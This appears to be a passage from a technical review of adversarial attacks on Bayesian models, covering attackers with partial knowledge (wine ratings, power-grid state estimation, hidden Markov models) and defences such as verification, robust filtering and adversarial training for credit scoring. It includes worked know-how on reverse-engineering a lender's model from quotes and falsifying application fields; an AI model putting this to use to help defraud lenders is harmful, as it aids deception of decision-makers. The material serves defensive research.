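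Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, agree that robustness is not guaranteed, and add that an attacker can target a Bayesian model's predictive distribution as well as its point prediction. The choice of prior may still make some difference. In *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), networks with a normal prior, which the proof assumes, had the lowest share of safe outcomes under attack. That comparison used a single gradient step against each of 100 sampled networks separately. Feng and colleagues recommend stronger attacks on the average prediction, which might change the ranking of the priors.

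## How much partial knowledge costs the attacker

An attacker who doesn't know the model can compute an attack on a substitute and hope that it also works on the real one. In a linear regression, a short calculation shows how much this costs. Let b be the true coefficients and b̂ the attacker's estimate, and let the attacker change the record by at most ε in straight-line distance. The attacker moves the record in the direction of b̂, which shifts the predicted mean by

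ε‖b‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between b and b̂. A fully informed attacker shifts it by ε‖b‖. An error of 10° therefore costs 1.5% of the shift, 30° costs 13% and 60° costs half.

It doesn't take many records to get the angle roughly right. Suppose the k inputs are independent and standardised and explain a share R² of the variance. An attacker who fits a regression to n records then has an error of roughly

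tan θ ≈ √[ (k − 1)(1 − R²) / (nR²) ].

With 11 inputs and an R² of 0.3, an attacker who estimates the coefficients from 100 records gets their direction wrong by about 26°, which is close enough to achieve 90% of the full shift. With 1,600 records, the attacker achieves more than 99%. Correlated inputs make the coefficients harder to estimate, so a real attacker would often need more data.

An attacker who wants to shift the model's output by a specific amount must also know how much to change the record. One who underestimates the coefficients by 10% will change it too much and overshoot the intended shift by 11%.

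### A winery without the agency's model

In the wine example, the winery wants the rating agency's neural network to value a bottle at 3 instead of about 1.4. Arce and colleagues tested four wineries that each had only partial knowledge and had to compute the attack on their own network. The table shows how far the agency's valuation remained from 3 when ε was 0.5. The last column converts this distance to a quality score, assuming the attacks fell short of 3 rather than overshooting it.

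| What the winery lacks | Distance from target | Approximate quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | Close to 0 | 10.5 |
| The network's architecture | Close to 0 | 10.5 |
| The 4 least predictive measurements | 0.43 | 9.7 |
| Two thirds of the training data | 0.73 | 9.1 |
| The 4 most predictive measurements | 1.36 | 7.0 |

Arce and colleagues describe even the last attack as reasonably effective. That seems generous, since it closed only about 15% of the gap in value. It looks better on quality, where it raised the score from about 5.8 to 7.0.

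The other attackers all pushed the score above 8, the highest score in the data. A winery that wanted a believable 7.5 could probably have got it with a third of the data, so the losses in the middle of the table mostly concern an impossible target. They may also come from extrapolation, because networks trained on different samples tend to give ordinary wines similar scores, but the data don't constrain their predictions for a wine that would score 10.

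Missing data weakened the attack more than a wrong architecture did, which is odd because different architectures should extrapolate differently too. The experiment can't settle this, because it used only one substitute architecture and the four runs in each setting differed only in small changes to the starting point of the search. The results could differ for another wine or another third of the data.

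In the tests with missing measurements, the attacker both knows less and can change less, because a winery that models only seven measurements also changes only those seven. In a linear regression, even a fully informed attacker who could change only some of the inputs would achieve only a fraction of the full shift, equal to the square root of those inputs' share of the total squared coefficients. Seven inputs give 80% of the full shift if all 11 coefficients are the same size, but only 32% if they are the seven weakest and account for a tenth of the squared total. A comparison with a white-box attacker confined to the same seven measurements would have separated the effect of knowing less from the effect of changing less.

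Arce and colleagues also gave each winery a target distribution with twice the original mean and twice the standard deviation. Only the winery without the four most predictive measurements did much worse than the white-box attacker. Its attack left a divergence of 19.63. If the network's predictions were about as spread out as the errors of the linear regression on the same data, the divergence before the attack was between 21 and 22, and that winery would have removed only about a tenth of it.

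Nearly all of that initial divergence comes from the difference in means, so the wineries could do well on this test without learning much about the spread.

At small ε, the winery with the seven best measurements beat the white-box attacker. The white-box attacker could have submitted the same record, so its search must have missed it, perhaps because a noisy search is harder with 11 inputs than with seven. Comparing against such a weak baseline understates how much missing knowledge hurts an attacker.

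### Why another dataset doesn't reveal the spread

Arce and colleagues also tested a less informed attacker on their simulated regression with two independent inputs. The attacker had a different dataset from the same source and a prior variance of 1/2 for each coefficient instead of 1.

Grey-box attacks on the mean matched the white-box attacks up to an ε of about 0.3, then did clearly worse. The white-box attacker also reached the target at about 0.3, which may explain the change. Below 0.3, both attackers use the whole allowance, so only the direction matters, and the substitute model gets that nearly right. Above 0.3, the grey-box attacker stops where the substitute model predicts the target value, but the real model predicts a different value there.

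Arce and colleagues found no successful attack on the whole distribution at any ε when the attacker wanted to quadruple the variance and keep the mean.

This is probably because moving the mean and changing the spread require different information, though this is an inference, not a finding of the paper. An attacker can estimate the coefficients, and so learn how to move the mean, from any large sample from the same source. The spread depends on the particular inputs in the decision-maker's own training data, because the prediction is least certain in directions where those inputs varied least. In this simulation, the inputs are independent and have equal variances, so chance alone determines which direction that is, and an attacker can't learn it from a second dataset.

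Suppose the decision-maker has 10 training records, and the predictive variance is 1 + u²/6 + v²/16, where u and v are distances from the centre in two perpendicular directions. Moving a record 4.3 units from the centre raises the variance to 4.1 along the first direction, but only to 2.2 along the second.

With so few records, errors in the coefficients also matter. Quadrupling the variance typically takes a move of about 5.5 units, depending on the direction. Two fits to separate sets of 10 records typically disagree by about 0.4 on how much the mean changes per unit, so a move that should leave the mean unchanged shifts it by about 2.2. Even with the wider prediction, this shift adds 0.6 to the divergence from the target, which was only 0.81 before the attack, so most of the gain disappears. This calculation assumes that the experiment used 10 records, like the earlier experiment on the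 spread. With 1,000 records, a white-box attacker would have failed too.

### Averaging over candidate models

An attacker who can't choose between several substitute models can use Bayesian model averaging, attacking the average of their predictions weighted by each model's probability. Arce and colleagues point out that this barely changes the search, because the attacker only has to pick a model at random, according to its probability, before drawing parameter values from it.

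The method can miss the target under every candidate model, as a small example shows. An attacker wants to raise a predicted mean from 0 to 3 by changing one input. The mean rises by 1 per unit of input under one candidate and by 3 under the other, and the attacker thinks the two equally likely. The average is 2 per unit, so the method chooses a change of 1.5. The prediction will then be either 1.5 or 4.5, with a squared error of 2.25 in both cases. Minimising the expected squared error would instead give a change of 1.2, with an expected squared error of 1.8.

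The problem is worse for an attack on the spread. If each candidate has a noise variance of 1, the average of the two distributions has a variance of 3.25 at a change of 1.5. An attacker trying to quadruple the variance would think the attack had almost worked, although the real prediction still has a variance of 1. The extra 2.25 comes from the attacker's uncertainty about the model. Averaging the attacker's objective over the candidates, as in the Gaussian attacks, avoids this error.

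Seeing some of the model's outputs would help the attacker choose between the candidates. Suppose the attacker submits an input of 1 and sees an output of 2.5, which includes a random error with standard deviation 1. The two candidates predict 1 and 3. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the steeper candidate rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The best change is then 1.08, and the expected squared error falls from 1.8 to 1.0. Without the random error, the attacker could identify the right candidate from a single output.

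Inputs on which the candidates disagree most are the most informative, but they may also be unusual enough to attract attention. Arce and colleagues propose this kind of updating but do not test it.

### How many records it takes to learn a covariance matrix

Research on power grids measures more directly how data replace knowledge. Grid operators estimate the state of the network from noisy measurements. In *Information-Theoretic Attacks in the Smart Grid*, Sun, Esnaola and colleagues (2017) simulated an attacker who knows how the measurements depend on the state but must estimate the covariance matrix of the state variables from past records.

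On a standard test network with 30 nodes, the attacker's average performance approached the full-knowledge level as the number of records grew. The amount of measurement noise had little effect on how quickly this happened. Every simulated attacker had more records than there were variables, so the results don't cover very small samples.

In theory, when the sample is large, doubling the number of records should roughly halve the attacker's loss. This is because errors in an estimated covariance matrix shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, and near the best attack the loss grows with the square of the error.

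The correlation between state variables had a larger effect. With full knowledge and moderate noise, the attack performed almost equally well at correlations of 0.1 and 0.8 between neighbouring variables. But with an estimated matrix, the attacker needed more records at 0.8 than at 0.1 to come equally close to full-knowledge performance.

Strong correlation between variables doesn't always make them harder to learn about. For 30 variables with this pattern of correlations, the typical relative error of an estimate from 100 records falls from 55% at a correlation of 0.1 to 29% at 0.8. The slower learning therefore probably comes from how this network's measurements combine the variables, and it might not appear in another application.

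*Learning Requirements for Stealth Attacks* (2019), by the same researchers, derives a limit on the average loss for any number of records. For large samples, the limit was close to the simulated values at both correlations. *Asymptotic Learning Requirements for Stealth Attacks on Linearized State Estimation* (2021) also considers an attacker who estimates the covariance matrix from a finite number of past states. The 2017 and 2019 papers leave only this matrix unknown, so they do not cover an attacker who is also unsure how the measurements depend on the state.

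### Uncertainty when the data are discrete

A hidden Markov model describes a sequence of hidden states, such as the parts of speech in a sentence, and the visible symbol that each state produces, such as a word. Each state has one list of probabilities for the next state and another for the symbol it produces. The decision-maker uses the symbols to infer the states. An attacker can only swap one symbol for another, not change it slightly.

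Caballero, Camacho and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data*, represent the attacker's beliefs about each list of probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution. Its precision, κ, acts like a count of imaginary past observations. If the attacker's mean belief about a probability is 0.85, the standard deviation is 0.036 when κ is 100 and 0.0036 when κ is 10,000. The attacker's swaps are also uncertain, and each takes effect with probability λ. In the tests, the objective subtracts a fixed penalty for each swap but none for an implausible sequence.

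In the Gaussian attacks, the attacker's beliefs affect the attack only through a few averages. That shortcut isn't available here, because the inferred probability of a state is a ratio of sums of long products of unknown quantities. Instead, the attacker draws many models from the prior, scores possible sequences on each, and keeps the sequence with the best average score.

The first test had three states, six symbols and five observations, so the attacker could try all 7,776 possible sequences. The attacker's beliefs were correct on average. With κ at 10,000 and λ at 0.95, changing one observation raised the probability of one state from almost 0 to 0.8. When the attacker wanted to hide a different state, one change lowered its probability from about 0.95 to 0.1.

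The published parameters show why one change was enough. The third observation is symbol 6, which state 1 produces with a probability of only 0.001. Symbol 1 has a probability of 0.699 in state 1, 0.1 in state 3 and 0.001 in state 2. Replacing the 6 with a 1 raises the calculated probability of state 1 at that point from 0.0002 to 0.82 and lowers that of state 2 from 0.95 to 0.04. If the replacement has a 5% chance of failing, the new probabilities are 0.78 and 0.08, consistent with the reported results.

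An attacker with κ at 100 would still know that symbol 1 points to state 1, so the same swap would remain a good choice. A higher chance of failure does more harm. With λ at 0.75, the two averages become 0.62 and 0.26.

Vague beliefs can mislead the attacker about rare symbols, however. If an attacker's belief about a probability has the correct average of 0.001 but κ is only 100, the median of that belief is about 0.000006. The natural logarithm of the probability then averages −15 under the belief, compared with a true value of −6.9. The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on logarithms, so this attacker greatly overestimates how much disruption a rare symbol can cause. With κ at 10,000, the average logarithm is almost exactly right.

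A larger test had 20 states, 20 symbols and 20 observations, and varied κ and λ separately. The table shows the results for the search method that generally made the fewest changes. The first two rows give the change in probability and the third gives the divergence.

| Attacker's aim | κ = 10,000, λ = 0.95 | κ = 100, λ = 0.95 | κ = 10,000, λ = 0.75 | κ = 100, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make one state look more likely | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.133 | 0.127 |
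| Make one state look less likely | 0.329 | 0.330 | 0.266 | 0.259 |
| Disrupt the whole distribution | 2.06 | 1.36 | 1.60 | 1.08 |

For the two attacks on a single state, vaguer beliefs made almost no difference. The chance that each swap succeeds, λ, mattered more, especially for the attacker who wanted to make a state look more likely. That attacker made about three swaps when λ was 0.95. Lowering λ to 0.75 cuts the chance that all three succeed from 86% to 42%, and the attacker then made fewer swaps.

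When the attacker's beliefs are vaguer, measured disruption of the whole distribution falls by about a third, but this is weak evidence that vague beliefs make attacks that much less effective. The scores may partly reflect an average over the attacker's beliefs instead of the damage to the true model. With λ at 0.95, disruption falls by 34% to 37% for all five search methods, including a partly random one that changed more than 80% of the observations. Such close agreement would be surprising if the fall came only from choosing worse attacks. With λ at 0.75, the falls vary more, from 25% to 35%.

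Search quality mattered more than κ for the attacker who wanted to make one state look more likely. With precise beliefs and reliable swaps, the partly random method reached only 0.167, compared with 0.266 in the table. There are about 10²⁶ possible sequences of this length, so even an attacker who knew the model exactly could miss the best one.

Caballero and colleagues also attacked a model that labels parts of speech, with 29 hidden states and a vocabulary of 300 words. When the attacker changed "six party talks" to "u.s. party talks" in one sentence, the probability that the model would label the changed word a singular proper noun rose by 0.77. The attacker had precise beliefs centred on the true model, but anyone who knows English could have thought of this swap, so general knowledge of a subject can sometimes replace knowledge of the parameters.

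### Features, data or parameters

Missing features limited the attacker most in the wine tests, and better statistics can't make up for them. An attacker who can't change the inputs that most affect the prediction can't produce most of the shift, even with perfect knowledge of the other coefficients.

How much an attacker needs the original training data depends on the aim of the attack. An attacker who wants to shift the mean of a prediction can use any reasonably large sample from the same source as the training data, but one who wants to change the spread of a Bayesian prediction may need the decision-maker's own training inputs, which are much harder to get.

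An attacker who is uncertain about the parameters loses little of the attack's effect if they know which inputs matter and in which direction. The single-state attacks on hidden Markov models and the main house-price attack fit this pattern. The loan attacker lost most of the effect because their prior was too vague for them to tell even whether a higher income raises or lowers the rate.

This ranking is based on a handful of models, and most of the tests gave the attacker beliefs centred on the truth or data from the right source. They provide much less evidence about attackers who are confidently wrong. More evidence may come slowly, because researchers in this area still often assume that the attacker has full knowledge. For example, in their 2026 work on poisoning, Naveiro and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the data, the prior, the likelihood and, when the target is a decision,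 the decision-maker's utility function.

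## What the decision-maker can do

### Keeping the parameters secret

Secrecy makes the best change to the inputs harder for an attacker to find, though it doesn't stop them from making changes. Caballero and colleagues therefore suggest that hiding a model's parameters may be a defence in its own right. The value of perfect information measures how much the attacker loses on average by not knowing the parameters. In the loan example, secrecy reduced the attacker's shift by two thirds.

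Keeping the model secret can hurt the attacker without helping the decision-maker. In the two-variable example with a correlation of 0.5, the uninformed attacker caused more disruption than the informed one, so a decision-maker with no detector would have been better off publishing the model.

The usual objection to secrecy is that outsiders can learn the model anyway. An employee can leak the coefficients, and outsiders can often work them out. The predicted mean in a regression with seven inputs depends on eight numbers, so anyone who gets exact predictions for eight sufficiently different records can solve for them. If a lender's website quotes a rate for any figures a visitor types in, the visitor can work out the model in minutes.

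Adding noise to the quotes slows an attacker down less than one might expect. Noise that varies as much as the quoted rates would make the quotes useless to honest customers, but if the inputs are independent, an attacker could still use 60 quotes to estimate the direction of the coefficients to within about 18°. That is accurate enough to achieve 95% of the full shift. Limiting the number of quotes per person works better, unless people share their quotes.

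Secrecy may also conflict with the law. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, which brings documentation and transparency duties.

These are good reasons not to rely on secrecy alone, but secrecy can still help as one of several defenses. In their paper on attacks, Arce and colleagues list it with protecting key inputs and reducing collinearity, and call all three partial solutions. Some details are also easier to keep secret than others. An attacker can work out the coefficients from quotes, but not the threshold at which a record goes to a human reviewer, and a lender can change that threshold overnight.

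### Verifying the fields that matter

A lender can prevent an attacker from falsifying a figure by checking it against an outside source. Suppose an attacker can change field i by up to δᵢ without being caught. In a linear regression with coefficients βᵢ, the largest possible shift in the mean is Σ|βᵢ|δᵢ, so verifying field i reduces it by |βᵢ|δᵢ. The lender should therefore prioritize fields by this product rather than by the coefficient alone, because an attacker may be able to change a field with a large coefficient only slightly without being caught.

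In the earlier regression on debt ratio and income, the maximum disruption is 1.125 if each figure can move by 1. Verifying income alone lowers this maximum to 0.5, while verifying the debt ratio alone lowers it to 0.125, a reduction of 89%.

Verification helps less when many fields matter equally. With 11 equal coefficients and the same allowance for each field, checking one field reduces the largest shift by 9%. If the limit is instead on the total size of the changes (an L1 limit), checking one field doesn't reduce the largest shift at all, because the attacker can change another field by the full amount.

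In the loan example, a single check would probably have blocked most of the white-box attack. The percentage of credit lines without a delinquency seems to account for about four fifths of the shift, and a lender can get that figure from a credit bureau.

Verifying one field also limits how far an attacker can falsify the fields that correlate with it. Suppose income and credit limit have a correlation of 0.8, and income is measured in standard deviations. If the lender knows the true credit limit, genuine incomes vary around their expected value with a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1. A false income can then be up to 1.2 units from that expected value and still pass a 5% test, compared with 2.0 units from the average if the lender tests income alone.

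### Shrinking the room for changes

Halving every change the attacker can make divides the maximum disruption by four. Lenders can do this by asking for payslips, and engineers by installing more precise sensors.

However, a more accurate sensor can let an attacker do more harm. In the tracking example, an error of one unit in the first reading caused a disruption of 2.5. Suppose a new sensor halves both the standard deviation of the noise and the largest error that passes unnoticed. The maximum disruption then rises to 6.25, and the error in the estimated position rises from 0.2 to 0.25. The filter gives more weight to a more accurate sensor, so a smaller error in the reading does more harm. The upgrade still improves the estimates when nobody interferes.

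### Collinear inputs and joint tests

When two inputs carry nearly the same information, a regression can give them large coefficients with opposite signs. An attacker can exploit this by moving the inputs in opposite directions. Let Y equal −x₁ + 2x₂ plus noise of variance 1, where the two standardised inputs have a correlation of 0.99. Moving the record a distance of 1 can shift the mean of Y by up to 2.24. If the decision-maker drops x₁ and refits the model, the coefficient on x₂ becomes 1.01, and the maximum disruption falls from 2.5 to 0.5, while the noise variance rises by only 2%.

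The decision-maker should still collect x₁ as a cross-check. The attack that shifts the mean by 2.24 gives an average record a D² of about 90, which any joint plausibility test would catch. A decision-maker who already runs such a test therefore gains much less from dropping the input.

When there are many inputs, a joint test still lets the attacker shift the predicted rate a lot, but adding a separate test on that rate substantially reduces the possible shift. If each test stops 2.5% of genuine records, the two together stop at most 5%. In the earlier case with seven inputs and an R² of 0.5, the maximum shift then falls from 3.8 standard deviations to 2.2. The added test also stops honest applicants whose predicted rates are unusually high or low.

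### Capping the response to extreme readings

The outlier-resistant filter of Duran-Martin and colleagues caps the otherwise unlimited response of a Gaussian model by giving surprising readings less weight. It raises the likelihood of each reading to the power W², where

W² = 1 / (1 + d²/c²).

Here d is the gap between the reading and its predicted value, measured in standard deviations of the sensor noise, and c sets how quickly the weight falls. The weighting has the same effect as dividing the noise variance by W². The table shows the result with c = 2 for the first reading in the tracking example, when the true reading equals its predicted value.

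| Error in the reading | Shift in position, standard filter | Shift in position, weighted filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.019 |
| 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.004 |

The attacker now does best with an error of about 0.45, which moves the estimate by half a standard deviation. Larger errors have less effect. The drawback is that the filter learns more slowly from genuine data. A genuine reading one typical deviation from its predicted value moves the estimate 20% less than before. Moderate errors in many successive readings can still add up.

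Capping the response to each reading isn't always enough. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) studies models that switch between regimes, such as calm and volatile markets, and create a new regime when the data fit none of the old ones. The paper proves that one extreme reading can still distort such a model without limit, even with the weighted likelihood. A new regime starts with wide uncertainty, so it fits the extreme reading better than any existing regime does, and the model becomes almost certain that a new regime has begun.

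Their remedy is to pool the evidence from a batch of readings before the model may switch. They give conditions under which this bounds the total influence of false readings. Larger batches give more protection but delay the detection of real changes. On order-book data, hourly electricity demand and a simulated system, the method reduced forecasting error by up to 67% compared with other online Bayesian methods. None of these tests involved an attacker who chose the worst possible readings, but the bound holds for readings of any size.

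The guarantee covers the observations, y, and assumes the explanatory features, x, are correct. It therefore suits tracking, where the attacker falsifies sensor readings, but not the lender's regression, where the attacker falsifies the features. Replacing the joint Gaussian with a heavier-tailed Student's t distribution doesn't limit how far false features can move the regression's prediction either. The predicted mean remains the same linear function of the features, and only the spread grows as the record becomes less plausible.

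A lender can impose a cruder cap by clipping, for instance by treating any income more than three standard deviations above average as exactly three above. This limits the damage but misprices loans to applicants who really do have very high incomes.

### Treating the received record as corrupted

In their October 2025 paper on defences, Arce and colleagues include the attack in the decision-maker's model. They treat the received record z as a randomly corrupted version of the true record z′, drawn from a distribution p(z | z′, θ) called the channel. It depends on the model's parameters θ because the attacker may know them. The channel can be simple Gaussian noise, a known attack with some randomness added, a mixture of attacks, or a neural network trained to do damage.

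One defence works backwards from z at prediction time. By Bayes' rule,

p(z′ | z, θ) ∝ p(z | z′, θ) p(z′).

A candidate for the true record is credible if genuine records like it are common and the attacker could plausibly have turned it into the record received. The prediction then averages over all the candidates, and over the parameters given the training data D:

p(y | z, D) = E_θ|D [ E_z′|z,θ [ p(y | z′, θ) ] ].

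This assumes that the outcome depends only on the true record, which is reasonable for loans, since lying about income doesn't change a borrower's ability to repay. The formula also assumes that a received record reveals almost nothing about θ. An "online" version drops this assumption and gives more weight to parameter values that explain the received record better. The decision-maker must also be able to compute the channel's probabilities, which isn't possible for many realistic attacks.

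Arce and colleagues avoid modelling p(z′) by using the training records in its place. The prediction becomes a weighted average of the predictions for those records, with the most weight on the ones the channel would most probably turn into z.

In the two-variable example with ρ = 0.8, suppose the decision-maker assumes that the channel adds noise of variance 0.25. The best guess at the true input is then 0.8z. Submitting 2 instead of 1 moves the predicted mean from 0.64 to 1.28, compared with 0.8 to 1.6 without the defence. The defence also raises the standard deviation of the prediction from 0.6 to 0.70, and disruption falls from 0.89 to 0.42. A large enough submission can still move the predicted mean by any amount, and an honest applicant whose true input is 1 gets a prediction of 0.64 instead of 0.8.

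The other defence prepares the model during training. It replaces the likelihood of each training outcome with an average over attacked versions of the record:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) ∏ᵢ E_zᵢ|z′ᵢ,θ [ p(yᵢ | zᵢ, θ) ].

This treats the outcome as if it depended on the corrupted record, which is false but favours parameters that predict well for both true and attacked records. The decision-maker needs no model of genuine inputs and makes later predictions in the usual way. Standard adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacked examples, is a special case. It assumes that the attacker always makes the worst possible change, and it keeps a single best estimate of θ.

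Arce and colleagues prove that the two defences generally give different predictions. Working backwards from the received record leaves some uncertainty about the true one, which widens the prediction even when the received record is average. Training against attacks does not widen the prediction in this way.

### How well the two approaches worked

Arce and colleagues tested both defences on Bayesian neural networks. In the table, the attack on handwritten digits takes 50 gradient steps, and the attack on wine scores also targets the model's uncertainty. The wine errors are root-mean-square errors.

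| Defence | Digits, clean | Digits, attacked | Wine error, clean | Wine error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 0.75 | 22.5 |
| Standard adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 0.76 | 8.6 |
| Training against a mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| Training against a learned attacker | 96% | 60% | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Inferring the clean input (online) | 89% | 81% | 1.11 | 1.08 |

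Training against random attacks preserved accuracy on clean data and recovered most of the accuracy lost to attacks. The comparison with standard adversarial training probably overstates its advantage. A version that used the same kind of single-step attack with added noise reached 96% on clean digits and 67% on attacked ones. The noise may explain some of its difference from the baseline, but the baseline lost nine points on clean digits and may have been poorly tuned.

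Inferring the clean input gave the best accuracy on attacked digits, but on the wine data it did worse than always predicting the average score. Its error was 1.11, while the scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.9. The error hardly changes under attack because the predictions barely depend on the measurements. Arce and colleagues attribute the poorer performance on clean data to oversmoothing.

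The defences did worst on Californian house values. Under three of the four attacks, the model trained on a mixture of attacks made larger errors than the undefended model. Inferring the clean input did about as well as no defence under those three attacks, but raised the error on clean data from 0.20 to 0.44. Only the attack that also targeted uncertainty did enough damage to the undefended model to make either defence worthwhile.

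The two approaches also differ in computing time. Training against attacks roughly doubled the training time per batch on the digits but did not slow prediction. Inferring the clean input raised the time for one digit from 1.6 milliseconds to almost 2.5 seconds, even with only 100 training records as candidates. For the regressions, it took about five times as long as an ordinary prediction, which would be no problem for a lender.

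### Adversarial training for credit scoring

Niewzwaag and colleagues tested adversarial training on about 396,000 Lending Club loans. They used logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer adapted to tabular data to predict whether a borrower will repay. The attacks could change only income, debt-to-income ratio, credit balance, credit utilisation, loan purpose and postcode. The gradient attacks moved each numerical field by up to a tenth of its range. For adversarial training, they attacked a fifth of the examples.

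The table shows the transformer's AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random repaid loan above a random default. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Salt-and-pepper noise sets randomly chosen numerical values to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories.

| Trained on | Clean test | Single gradient step | Salt-and-pepper noise | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.864 | 0.856 |
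| Single gradient step | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.858 | 0.894 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.879 | 0.853 |
| Mixture of attacks | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.875 | 0.917 |

Training the model on gradient attacks or random corruption alone did not make it more resistant to the other. Training on a mixture of both gave the most balanced protection, so Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend it when a lender doesn't know what attackers will do.

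The 0.980 needs careful interpretation, because it means that the model ranked attacked applications more accurately than honest ones. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack always shifts the figures by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. The attack also seems to have altered only loans that ended in default, since each model classified exactly the same share of repaid loans correctly on the clean and gradient-attacked test sets. If so, any sign of tampering identified a default. In practice, borrowers who go on to repay may also exaggerate their income, and an attacker could choose a less recognisable change.

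Training on attacks lowered AUC on clean data by at most 0.006 in any of the three models. After training on single-step attacks, the transformer's accuracy on clean data rose from 82.4% to 84.6%, but the share of defaults it caught fell from 75.9% to 68.4%. Missed defaults are usually the more expensive mistakes. Since AUC barely changed, a lender could probably catch most of these defaults again by lowering the threshold for predicting a default.

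Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the study on loans from another platform, Prosper, where the models were much less accurate even before any attack. The neural network's AUC fell from 0.698 to 0.588 under the single-step attack. Training on that attack raised it to 0.811, again above the clean result, and training on the mixture raised it to 0.761. The transformer, which had gained most on the Lending Club data, improved only modestly.

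The paper acknowledges that its attacks are stylised and leave out borrowers' incentives and lenders' checks. The Lending Club model also uses the interest rate and the platform's credit grade, which the attacks hold fixed. In practice, a false income could improve both, so the experiment may understate the damage.

### When the decision-maker's beliefs are wrong

Like a grey-box attacker, the decision-maker has only beliefs about the other side. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) expresses these beliefs as probability distributions over what the attacker gains from each misclassification and how the attacker expects the classifier to respond. The decision-maker then draws a genuine record, simulates the attacker's best change to it, and keeps the draw only if the result resembles the record received. The kept draws form a sample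 of likely true records.

The difficult part is modelling what the attacker believes about the classifier, which could lead to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Gallego and colleagues stop the chain by centring the attacker's beliefs on the classifier's own predictions, averaged over likely original records, with some uncertainty around them. In their malware example, the accuracy of a classifier built without accounting for the attacker fell from 69% to 42% when the attacker changed up to four of 76 features.

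The two-variable example shows how much accuracy the decision-maker loses when its beliefs are wrong. It assumes that the channel adds noise of a certain variance and corrects for it, but the actual variance may differ. The table gives the average squared error of the prediction when ρ = 0.8.

| Assumed noise variance | No corruption | Actual variance 0.25 | Actual variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
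| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Preparing for heavy corruption that never comes makes a decision-maker's error 44% larger than necessary, and ignoring heavy corruption that does come makes it 47% larger. The middle assumption is never far from the best, so it is a sensible choice for someone who has little idea how much corruption to expect.

The digit experiments by Arce and colleagues include an extreme case of the same mistake. A network trained only on examples from the learned attacker, as if every record were false, classified 59% of clean digits correctly, compared with 96% when half the training examples were clean.

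The table treats corruption as random noise, but a real attacker can respond to the defence. If the decision-maker multiplies every input by 0.8, an attacker who knows this can submit 2.5 instead of 2 and get the same predicted mean as before. This works only if the larger change still passes the checks on the inputs.
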